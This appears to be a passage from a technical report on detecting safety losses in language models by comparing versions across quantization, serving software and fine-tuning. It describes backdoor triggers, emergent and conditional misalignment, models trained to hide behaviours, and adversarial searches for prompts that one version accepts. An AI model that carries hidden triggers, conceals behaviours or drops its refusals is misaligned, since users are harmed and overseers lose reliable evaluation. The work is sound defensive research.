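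*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows that the list of failing prompts can grow a lot while the overall rate of unsafe answers stays almost the same. Broadwater and Broadwater gave a small Qwen model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. The rate of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Some of the extra prompts may be false positives, because the automatic labels agreed with a person's on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers, and with 150 answers per prompt the classifier has many chances to label a safe answer unsafe.

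The invented example assumed a perfect classifier. With a real one, 15 extra false positives among the variant's refusals would produce the entire net rise. Someone should therefore read the answers behind all 35 changed verdicts, much as a compiler tester examines each mismatch. This won't reveal cases where the classifier made the same mistake about both models, so that person should also check a sample of the verdicts that agreed.

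### When the variant never fails

A test may also end with no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the planted compiler faults. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody has a particular side effect. If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful prompts, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 answers per million such requests.

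This holds only if the prompts are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than a thousand different requests. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the bounds are weaker. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts concern weapons, the upper bound for weapons is 6%.

Sending one prompt n times measures only how often the model fails on that prompt. Five safe answers prove very little, since a model that fails on a prompt 45% of the time will still give five safe answers about one time in 20. In the experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, 4,923 prompts had no failures in five runs, and 790 of them had at least one failure in the next 150 runs.

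Even a very large sample bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. A model that refuses a thousand plainly worded requests in English could still often comply with the same requests in another language, in code, or at the end of a long conversation.

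## Does comparison reveal safety lost when a model is quantized or run on different software?

Quantizing a language model or moving it to different software is the change most like compiling a program. The developer wants the same behavior with fewer computing resources, just as a programmer who switches from `-O0` to `-O2` wants the same output sooner. Any real difference in behavior is therefore unwanted, and the original model is a natural reference for comparison.

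### Testing the compiler underneath the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. To answer a prompt, a computer multiplies and adds billions of them. On TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, the XLA compiler produces the instructions for this arithmetic. XLA gets much of its speed from fusion, which merges many operations into one so that intermediate results never leave the chip.

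Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, describe how Google looks for faults in XLA. The ordinary test suite has nearly 200,000 cases, but miscompilations still get past it. The team therefore added three kinds of differential testing:

- A generator inspired by Csmith writes random programs, and the team compares the TPU's results with those of a simple reference program.
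- Google already had a tool that tries many ways of dividing up an operation to find the fastest. The team made it also check each candidate's results against those of the default settings. This tests operations from real models at almost no extra cost.
- AI agents read the compiler's code, write tests aimed at particular parts of it and draft fixes for people to review.

The team has resolved more than 142 bugs this way, most of them silent miscompilations, and has another 103 fixes under review. In one case, a program converted 1.75 to an integer, which gives 1, and then calculated a running total of four copies. The totals should have been 1, 2, 3, 4, but XLA skipped the conversion, so they began 1.75, 3.5.

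Fusion can change the rounding, so the team, like the makers of GraphicsFuzz, accepts small differences instead of requiring exact equality. The condition A(x) = B(x) becomes

|A(x) − B(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. If ε is too small, harmless rounding causes false alarms. If it is too large, real faults pass.

Another fault shows how hard it is to choose ε. Some programs calculate the difference between a number and its value rounded to 16 bits. The nearest 16-bit value to 1.0003 is 1, so the difference is 0.0003. XLA skipped the rounding and kept such numbers at 32 bits, which made the intermediate value more accurate but the calculated difference exactly 0. A tester using ε = 0.001 would have accepted that answer. Cano and colleagues found the fault by ranking operations by relative error, which was 100% here. The fault disappeared when engineers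 split the fused operation to inspect it, because splitting it forced the rounding. The team now pauses the chip and reads the intermediate values directly.

Invalid inputs caused as much trouble as undefined behavior does in C. The square root of a negative number gives the value "not a number", which doesn't equal anything, including itself, so two correct results count as a mismatch. Two infinite results count as equal, which can hide a bug. The team works backward through each operation to find a range of inputs that avoids both problems. It also makes the reference program imitate the TPU's own approximations of functions such as logarithms. According to Cano and colleagues, even a 5% rate of false positives is "fatal to developer adoption", because engineers who have wasted hours on a false alarm ignore the next one.

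The engineers also doubted that bugs under unusual settings mattered, much as McKeeman's colleagues had. Then the daily comparison flagged a fault, and a few days later, before the team had released a fix, a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100. After that, the team gave such findings priority, and it was already working on a fix when another customer's search system silently lost about 30% of its top results.

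### How a compiler fault degraded Claude

An XLA fault also affected users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this fault and two others that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on each.

The compiler fault affected how Claude chose its next token on TPUs. Before choosing at random, the software discards very unlikely tokens. It used an approximate method to find the most likely ones quickly. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

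An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally vanished at temperature 0, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits, but XLA ran some of the operations with 32, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

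That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. They then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups before a release. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its final answer can still be right. Anthropic also blamed its reliance on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

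A benchmark can miss such a fault because the drop in score can be smaller than the sampling error. One of the other two faults at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If a model normally scores 80% on 1,000 questions and gets every misrouted question wrong, misrouting at that rate lowers its score by about 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points. At the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, which could have lowered the score by up to 13 points. An evaluation would have detected that drop only if it ran on the production servers, and Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations there continuously. It has also developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably.

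The postmortem is about lost quality and doesn't report any unsafe answers, but a dropped token could also be the first word of a refusal.

### One model from many hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies may sell access to the same one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K2, compares these hosts with its own service. Its test is about tool calls, in which a model asks other software to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and records whether the model makes a tool call. The score is

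F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of requests on which both services call a tool, b the number on which only the host does, and c the number on which only Moonshot's service does.

For the K2 Thinking model, Moonshot's service scored only about 76% when compared with itself, because the test runs at temperature 1, which makes outputs vary between runs. Moonshot set the pass mark at 73% to allow for this noise. In the test of November 15, 2025, 12 of the 14 other services and setups passed. The two that failed were Novita, with 72.2%, and Chutes, with 68.1%. Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 from Moonshot's own service. For an older version of K2 run at a lower temperature, the pass mark was 80%, and the lowest score was 50.6%.

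A host could change the outcome of more than 100 requests and still pass. If two services each make 1,958 calls, a score of 76% means they disagree on about 940 of the 4,000 requests, and 73% means about 1,060. Moonshot AI also checks whether each tool call has the correct format, which exposes different faults. With the older model, Groq's calls all had the correct format, but Groq failed the comparison because it made them on different requests.

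Many of the differences come from settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) traced a significant share of complaints about odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. It introduced a broader test that first checks those settings, then runs benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults, such as long mathematics problems that reveal damage from quantization. The test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Old software can also cause differences. The programmer Simon Willison reported that one model scored low on Microsoft's Azure because an outdated serving program ignored the user's choice of how much reasoning the model should do.

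Unlike these tests, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) measures safety. This self-published study ran three small models on three serving programs: Ollama, vLLM and TGI. Ollama used 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and the other two used 16-bit weights. Each setup received the same 468 safety prompts at temperature 0.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Overall safety score |
|---|---|
| Ollama, 4-bit | 85.8% |
| Ollama, 8-bit | 87.6% |
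| vLLM, 16-bit | 62.8% |
| TGI, 16-bit | 62.5% |

The more precise versions were less safe, so lost precision can't be the explanation. According to the report, the cause may be the chat template, which adds the markers that separate instructions, user messages and answers. Ollama takes the template from the model file, while the other two programs build the prompt from separate configuration files. The experiment can't confirm this, because the file format, software and precision all changed together. The gap was much smaller for the other two models, at about 3 to 7 points. Refusals were identified by simple text patterns, which agreed with a second judge only slightly better than chance. Still, the result is a reason for caution when comparing a quantized model on one program with the original on another.

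Customers of a commercial service may not know what they are comparing. *The name is not the model*, a 2026 forum post, describes sending the same 100 harmful requests, with instructions to be as helpful as possible, to Google's `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` through two routes. The median rate of harmful answers across eleven language-model judges was 57% on one route and 12% on the other. Two routes that reported the same dated version also behaved very differently. On a single route, the rate at which the model accepted the requests fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days, so the reference for comparison was changing too.

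The cause is unknown. The post rules out quantization because rounding errors should change verdicts equally in both directions, but that argument is weak, since quantization can reduce refusals far more often than it increases them. Testing one model on two routes also can't show how common such gaps are. Difficulty identifying the served model is widespread, though. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined public documentation from 13 providers and found none that fully connected the version tested for safety to the version users reach.

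### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization changes a model's weights. In the simplest form of quantization, the software divides each weight by a common step size, rounds the result to an integer and stores the integer. To use the weight, it multiplies the integer by the step size. Suppose four weights are 0.70, −0.24, 0.13 and 0.04. With 4 bits, the integers can run from −7 to 7, so a step of 0.1 covers the largest weight. With 8 bits, they can run from −127 to 127, and the step is about 0.0055.

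| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Value after 4-bit storage | 8-bit integer | Value after 8-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 |
| −0.24 | −2 | −0.20 | −44 | −0.243 |
| 0.13 | 1 | 0.10 | 24 | 0.132 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.039 |

Multiplying these weights by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the results gives 0.77 for the original weights, 0.766 for the 8-bit version and 0.60 for the 4-bit version.

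Suppose this sum is the score for beginning an answer with a refusal, and the score for beginning with "Sure" is 0.70. At temperature 0, the original and the 8-bit version refuse, while the 4-bit version complies. If the score for "Sure" were 0.30, all three would refuse. Real models combine billions of weights, and many of the errors cancel out, but quantization is still most likely to undo a refusal on prompts where the original model was already close to complying.

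### Do quantized models refuse less?

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety later or not at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good quality justifies skipping the safety test. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. It measured quality mainly by comparing the models' answers with reference texts, and it measured safety with harmful requests and tests of truthfulness and bias.

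Kadadekar found nine cases in which refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose. Seven came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods of storing weights with 4 bits.

| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 points | −61.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
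| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would have approved all seven. These were among just 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions in the study. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers and none of these findings changed, but no person checked the labels.

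Refusal rates changed much less with GGUF, a file format common on personal computers. At 5 to 8 bits, they changed by at most 2.7 points. The most common 4-bit version stayed within that range, although Kadadekar rejected one of its six models on other grounds. The number of bits alone therefore can't explain losses of 50 points or more with AWQ and GPTQ. The quantization method may be responsible, but part of the loss could also come from chat templates if they differed between the versions compared.

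In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Quantizing to 4 bits with AWQ raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 29.8% to 42.4% for Llama and from 9.4% to 17.9% for Gemma. At 8 bits, Llama's rate was 39.1%. Llama's score on a test of general usefulness hardly changed.

These figures come from tests at a temperature of 0.95, where the success rate rose by 12.6 points after quantization. The paper also reports a success rate of 0.3% for the original Llama at its ordinary settings. Comparing that with the 42.4% would overstate the effect of quantization, because most of the difference comes from the sampling settings.

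Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model further while quantizing it. When the training examples were all harmless, success rates for the 4-bit Llama ranged from 16.9% to 42.3%. But the extra training can itself weaken safety, so these results don't isolate the effect of quantization.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports the smallest effects. It applied two 4-bit and three 8-bit methods to Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On two English sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose by less than 3 points in every usable version, and in some it fell. The differences were larger on a third set, given in three languages. Llama with GPTQ had the biggest drops in safety.

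| Language of the prompts | Safe answers, original Llama | Safe answers, GPTQ version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 78.7% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 15.3% |

Testing only in English would have missed most of this. But the judge could also label an answer invalid if it was nonsensical or unrelated to the request, so fewer safe answers doesn't necessarily mean more harmful ones.

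One version was so damaged that it produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the automatic classifiers labeled 100% of its answers to the first two prompt sets as harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded that version. A tester who saw only the score would have reported the broken output as a complete loss of safety.

### Why the results disagree

Two of the teams tested Gemma-7B-Instruct quantized to 4 bits with AWQ. Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks rose by 8.5 points. Al Hakim and colleagues found that they rose by 2.6 points on one set of prompts and fell by 0.7 on another. The most likely explanations for the difference are the prompts, the sampling settings and the classifiers. A high temperature makes a model more likely to comply even before quantization, which leaves more prompts near the point where a small error can change the verdict.

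The choice of models also matters. Kadadekar's largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, while the other two teams tested models with 7 or 8 billion. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods, and studies in which moderate quantization made models harder to attack. None of the three teams tested models close in size to today's leading ones, so their percentages are weak evidence about how much safety those larger models would lose.

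The evidence supports testing every quantized version directly, because the loss of safety can be large, and neither the number of bits nor the quality score reliably predicts it. Someone can also build a model that passes safety tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, so testers need to check the version people will use.

Al Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by keeping some weights at 16 bits. They estimated how strongly each weight affects the model's responses to harmful prompts and to questions about social groups, then subtracted its effect on ordinary text. In the main experiment, they kept the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits and stored the rest at 4 bits. This averages 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks by only about 30%, compared with 75% if every weight is stored at 4 bits. Keeping 20% at 16 bits, which would average 6.4 bits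 per weight, also reduced harmful answers in a smaller test on Llama.

The protected Llama gave safe answers to 66.1% of the Korean prompts, compared with 15.2% for the original. This improvement is welcome, but it means the method did more than preserve the original's behavior. A tester looking for any difference from the original would flag the change.

### Searching for prompts that separate two versions

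All of these tests use fixed lists of prompts, which may include few near the boundary between refusing and complying. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrecisionDiff, which searches for such prompts. It runs one model at two precisions and repeatedly alters a harmful request, using information from both versions to look for wording that one refuses and the other accepts.

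Most of the experiments compared two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, which divide their bits differently between range and precision. The team started from 50 harmful requests and allowed up to 200 rounds of changes.

| Search method | Requests with a disagreement, Vicuna 7B | Requests with a disagreement, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| General-purpose fuzzing tool | 8% | 0% |
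| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Search for a prompt that one version accepts | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

This comparison doesn't include the original, unaltered requests, so it doesn't directly measure how much better PrecisionDiff does than a fixed list. The nearest substitute is the undirected search in the first three rows, which found disagreements for at most 8% of requests. With up to 500 rounds, PrecisionDiff found a disagreement between 16-bit and 8-bit integer formats for 98% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. By contrast, the 8-bit versions that Al Hakim and colleagues tested with fixed English prompts usually looked about as safe as the originals.

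The two kinds of result are compatible because they measure different things. Testing on a fixed list of prompts estimates how often a version fails on prompts of that kind. PrecisionDiff shows that at least one disagreement exists, after up to hundreds of attempts to find it. Similarly, Csmith found hundreds of compiler bugs that seldom affect ordinary software.

The disagreements also occur in both directions. When Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that only the float16 version accepted, they succeeded for 62% to 92% of requests with 200 rounds, depending on the model. The search for prompts that only the bfloat16 version accepted succeeded for 52% to 72%. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that one format is less safe overall. Testing that would require comparing the two versions on prompts chosen without favoring either.

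The main experiments had an unusually good control. Two copies of a model at the same precision gave bit-for-bit identical output, so every mismatch came from the change in precision. When the team turned on random sampling in a further experiment, the yield for Llama 2 rose from 68% to 90%, but those mismatches can't all be attributed to precision, because even two runs of the same version can disagree under sampling. The classifier was also crude. It judged only the first sentence of each answer, so an answer that began by agreeing and then said nothing harmful would still count as a failure.

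### Looking for damage before the answer begins

Comparing intermediate code revealed compiler faults that comparing printed output would have missed. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) try something similar with language models. They read a model's internal state after it has processed a prompt but before it writes anything. At each layer, they use a mathematical tool to find the 100 words the model is most prepared to use, then count how many are on a fixed list of words about danger, illegality and refusal.

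They do this for 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that merely sound alarming. The result is a number called SafetyAUC:

SafetyAUC = P(count for a random harmful prompt > count for a random harmless prompt).

A value of 0.5 means the signal can't separate the two groups, and 1 means it always can. The method doesn't need a judge and takes one pass through the model per prompt, instead of one for every token of an answer.

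The team tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most about 0.01. At 4 bits, SafetyAUC fell by 0.041 from 0.895 for Qwen3 1.7B. It barely changed for the ordinary Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but words associated with complying became relatively more common on harmful prompts.

None of these three models gave more harmful answers at 4 bits. For Qwen3 1.7B, the share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The experiment can't show whether the internal change is an early sign of weakness that other prompts would expose or makes no difference to behavior. In the compiler test, by contrast, the researchers knew that every internal difference came from a fault they had planted.

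A strong danger signal also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Qwen3-SafeRL, which had extra safety training, had a SafetyAUC of 0.976, yet the grader marked 34.5% of its answers to harmful prompts as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues think many of these may be false positives, because the answers typically contain a warning that the request is illegal, followed by an alternative. They warn that passing the internal comparison "is not a safety certification" and recommend using it as a first check before testing the model's answers.

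## Does comparison reveal safety lost through fine-tuning or a new prompt?

Comparison can reveal safety lost through fine-tuning or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but the tester has to know which differences the developer wanted. Developers quantize a model to get the same behavior from a smaller file, but they fine-tune it or give it a new prompt to change its behavior. A mismatch with the reference may therefore be the change they wanted.

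### Differences the developer wanted

In an invented example, a hospital fine-tunes a general-purpose model to help its nurses. A nurse asks for the usual dose of paracetamol for a 20-kilogram child. The original model refuses and suggests asking a pharmacist. The fine-tuned model multiplies 15 milligrams per kilogram by 20 and answers 300 milligrams.

| Request | Original model | Medical model | Meaning of the mismatch |
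|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks for a child's usual dose | Refuses | Answers 300 mg | The fine-tuning worked |
| The same question | Refuses | Answers 3,000 mg | The new model makes a dangerous mistake |
| Someone wants to slip a sedative into a colleague's drink | Refuses | Suggests an amount | Safety regression within medicine |
| Someone wants an email that tricks people out of their passwords | Refuses | Writes it | Safety regression outside medicine |

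A test that records only whether each model refused would give the same result in all four rows. Agreement between the models isn't reassuring either, because the fine-tuning has failed if both refuse the nurse's question.

Undefined behavior in C causes a similar problem, since two correct compilers may disagree on a program that contains it. The medical example is closer to unspecified behavior, because the hospital might accept an answer of 300 milligrams with or without advice to check the label, but not an answer of 3,000 milligrams.

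Two compilers share one set of permitted outputs, R(x), whereas the original model and the medical model each have their own, R_A(x) and R_B(x). Even if each set has only one member, the outputs A(x) and B(x) can differ and both be right.

The comparison with C fails because a standard defines which differences C permits, and tools can check many programs against it. A medical assistant has no such standard unless the hospital writes one, and even a rule such as "answer dosage questions from clinicians" requires someone to judge who is a clinician. The hospital also can't discard medical questions the way a compiler tester can discard every program with undefined behavior, because nurses will ask those questions.

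Before fine-tuning starts, a developer can list the changes it intends to make, then use one oracle for those changes and another for all other behavior. If the model is being fine-tuned to answer medical questions, for example, pharmacists can check those answers against published doses. The original model remains a reasonable reference for everything else.

### Ordinary training data

Fine-tuning can weaken safety in areas the developer never meant to change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 from each of 11 categories based on the companies' usage policies. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and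 the table gives the share that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A standard set of harmful prompts reveals this kind of loss easily. Even the smallest rise, from 0.6% to 12.1%, means about 38 more harmful answers out of 330, far too many to be noise. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst categories, so a smaller test that left them out would have understated the loss. Both models are very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

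Qi and colleagues also built a model that would have come close to passing the same test. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the standard requests, compared with 1.8% for the original, a difference of about eight answers. When three specific nonsense words followed each request, the rate was 63.3%. A tester who didn't know the words would almost certainly not have found them by trying random requests.

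### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a change that is hard to detect by testing a model with harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

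Standard sets of harmful prompts mainly test whether a model complies with a harmful request. Many of Betley's questions were innocent, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and the harmful idea came from the model. A tester who counted refusals could have missed the problem, because a good answer to such a question is not a refusal.

Betley's questions can also miss safety lost through fine-tuning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions twice, once in the standard form and once with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text.

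| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the Python prompt even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior produced models that looked safe on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt hinted at code. A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. That version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make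 a quick buck "in the maritime industry".

A developer who has the training data can look for such effects by adding features of that data to the test prompts. The original model should receive the same altered prompts, since those features alone might change its answers. An outside tester without the data has to guess which features to add.

A single overall score can hide changes as well. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and compared all 104 results with the original models. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each behavior it calculates

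Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. If the rate rises from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.4, because the model has used up two-fifths of the room it had to get worse.

EMERGE deals with intended differences in two ways. It leaves out test items on the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't lose points for giving bad medical advice. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Any effect of the subject matter or of fine-tuning in general should appear in the control too. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior, which is good evidence that the bad answers in the training data caused the change.

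The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B and had no clear relationship to model size. Betley's eight questions showed the overall amount of change well, but not what kind of change it was. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset scored zero on those questions, although its Δ for discrimination was 0.18. A dataset of bad mathematics also scored zero, but its Δ for deception was 0.31.

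Counting refusals would also have been misleading, because Gemma 3 12B refused 2.5 points more often after fine-tuning even though all eight bad behaviors increased. Reading only its answers to dangerous requests would have shown a small part of the change, since Δ was 0.083 for dangerous content and 0.587 for deception.

Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers. Some of the change may also come from lost ability. Ministral, the worst performer, lost 6.7 points on tests of general capability, and a less capable model makes more false statements even if its tendency to deceive hasn't changed.

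### Searching for differences nobody predicted

All these tests check for harms that somebody has already thought of. In model diffing, researchers instead look for any systematic differences between two models and describe them. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this using only the models' answers. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected both models' answers to each.

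In the simpler method, an ordinary language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in one sentence, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. A third model processes all the answers, and the autoencoder identifies which features become active. The method then lists the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers.

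A judge checked each reported difference by looking for it in answers to 500 new prompts. A difference's frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the behavior appears, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the behavior is stronger in the model named in the report. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

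Both methods succeeded with a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One reported difference was that the fine-tuned model gave unethical or dangerous advice. This difference had an accuracy of 100% but appeared in only 3.4% of answer pairs, so someone reading 20 random pairs would have an even chance of seeing no example. The simpler method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

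Both methods failed on a Gemma model that had been fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. They detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, namely shorter answers and occasional repetition, but missed the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts. Few of those prompts were likely to elicit it. A better way of comparing the answers would not have helped, just as it would not reveal a compiler bug that no test program triggers.

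A tester with access to the models' token scores can sometimes detect a change that doesn't reach the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for every token v that could come next after a passage x,

Δ(v, x) = (score from the fine-tuned model) − (score from the original).

At each position, the researchers list the 100 tokens whose scores increase the most, then count which tokens are listed most often across the whole text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score at every position, even where it would never choose the word.

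They tried this on a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems grade answers, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. One of the false beliefs was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and another concerned Kotlin code. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Spanish and other non-English text produced color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

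The researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know to investigate that topic but not what was wrong. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

Other tools focus on the fine-tuned model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors that direct questions don't reveal. An AI agent investigating them did best with tools that send many varied prompts, and less well with tools that examine a model's internals. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) added a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behavior. This method detected all seven planted behaviors, though the descriptions contained some false claims.

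None of these methods can show whether the developer intended a difference. A good diffing tool would report that the medical model answers dosage questions, but someone at the hospital would have to recognize this as the purpose of the fine-tuning.

### Checking a model's activations

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tests whether someone has altered a model's safety training without reading any of its answers. The method uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a prompt. Messenger wrote 16 pairs of prompts that resemble each other except that one is harmful, such as a request for help building a weapon and a request for help building a birdhouse. The tool finds the direction in which the average activations for the two groups differ, then measures

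separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / (typical spread within a group).

A separation above 3.5 is a pass, and one below 2 is critical. The idea is that safety training teaches a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, so a small separation suggests this training is missing or damaged.

Messenger tested 14 models, including ordinary chat models, models without safety training and models with weakened safety training. He classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, and the tool got 10 of 14 right (71%). Two of the four errors are debatable. For example, the tool flagged a Mistral model labeled as an ordinary chat model, but that model complied with 95% of harmful requests in a separate test.

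The separation predicted behavior only moderately well. Its correlation with the rate of compliance on 20 harmful requests was −0.546, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance between models. The measurement is also imprecise. Messenger estimated the uncertainty for three kinds of prompts in each of the 14 models, and 26 of the 42 confidence intervals included the pass mark.

Two altered models passed despite complying with nearly everything.

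| Model | Separation | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Gemma model | 4.54 | 100% | 5% |
| Altered Llama model | 5.45 | 97% | 57% |

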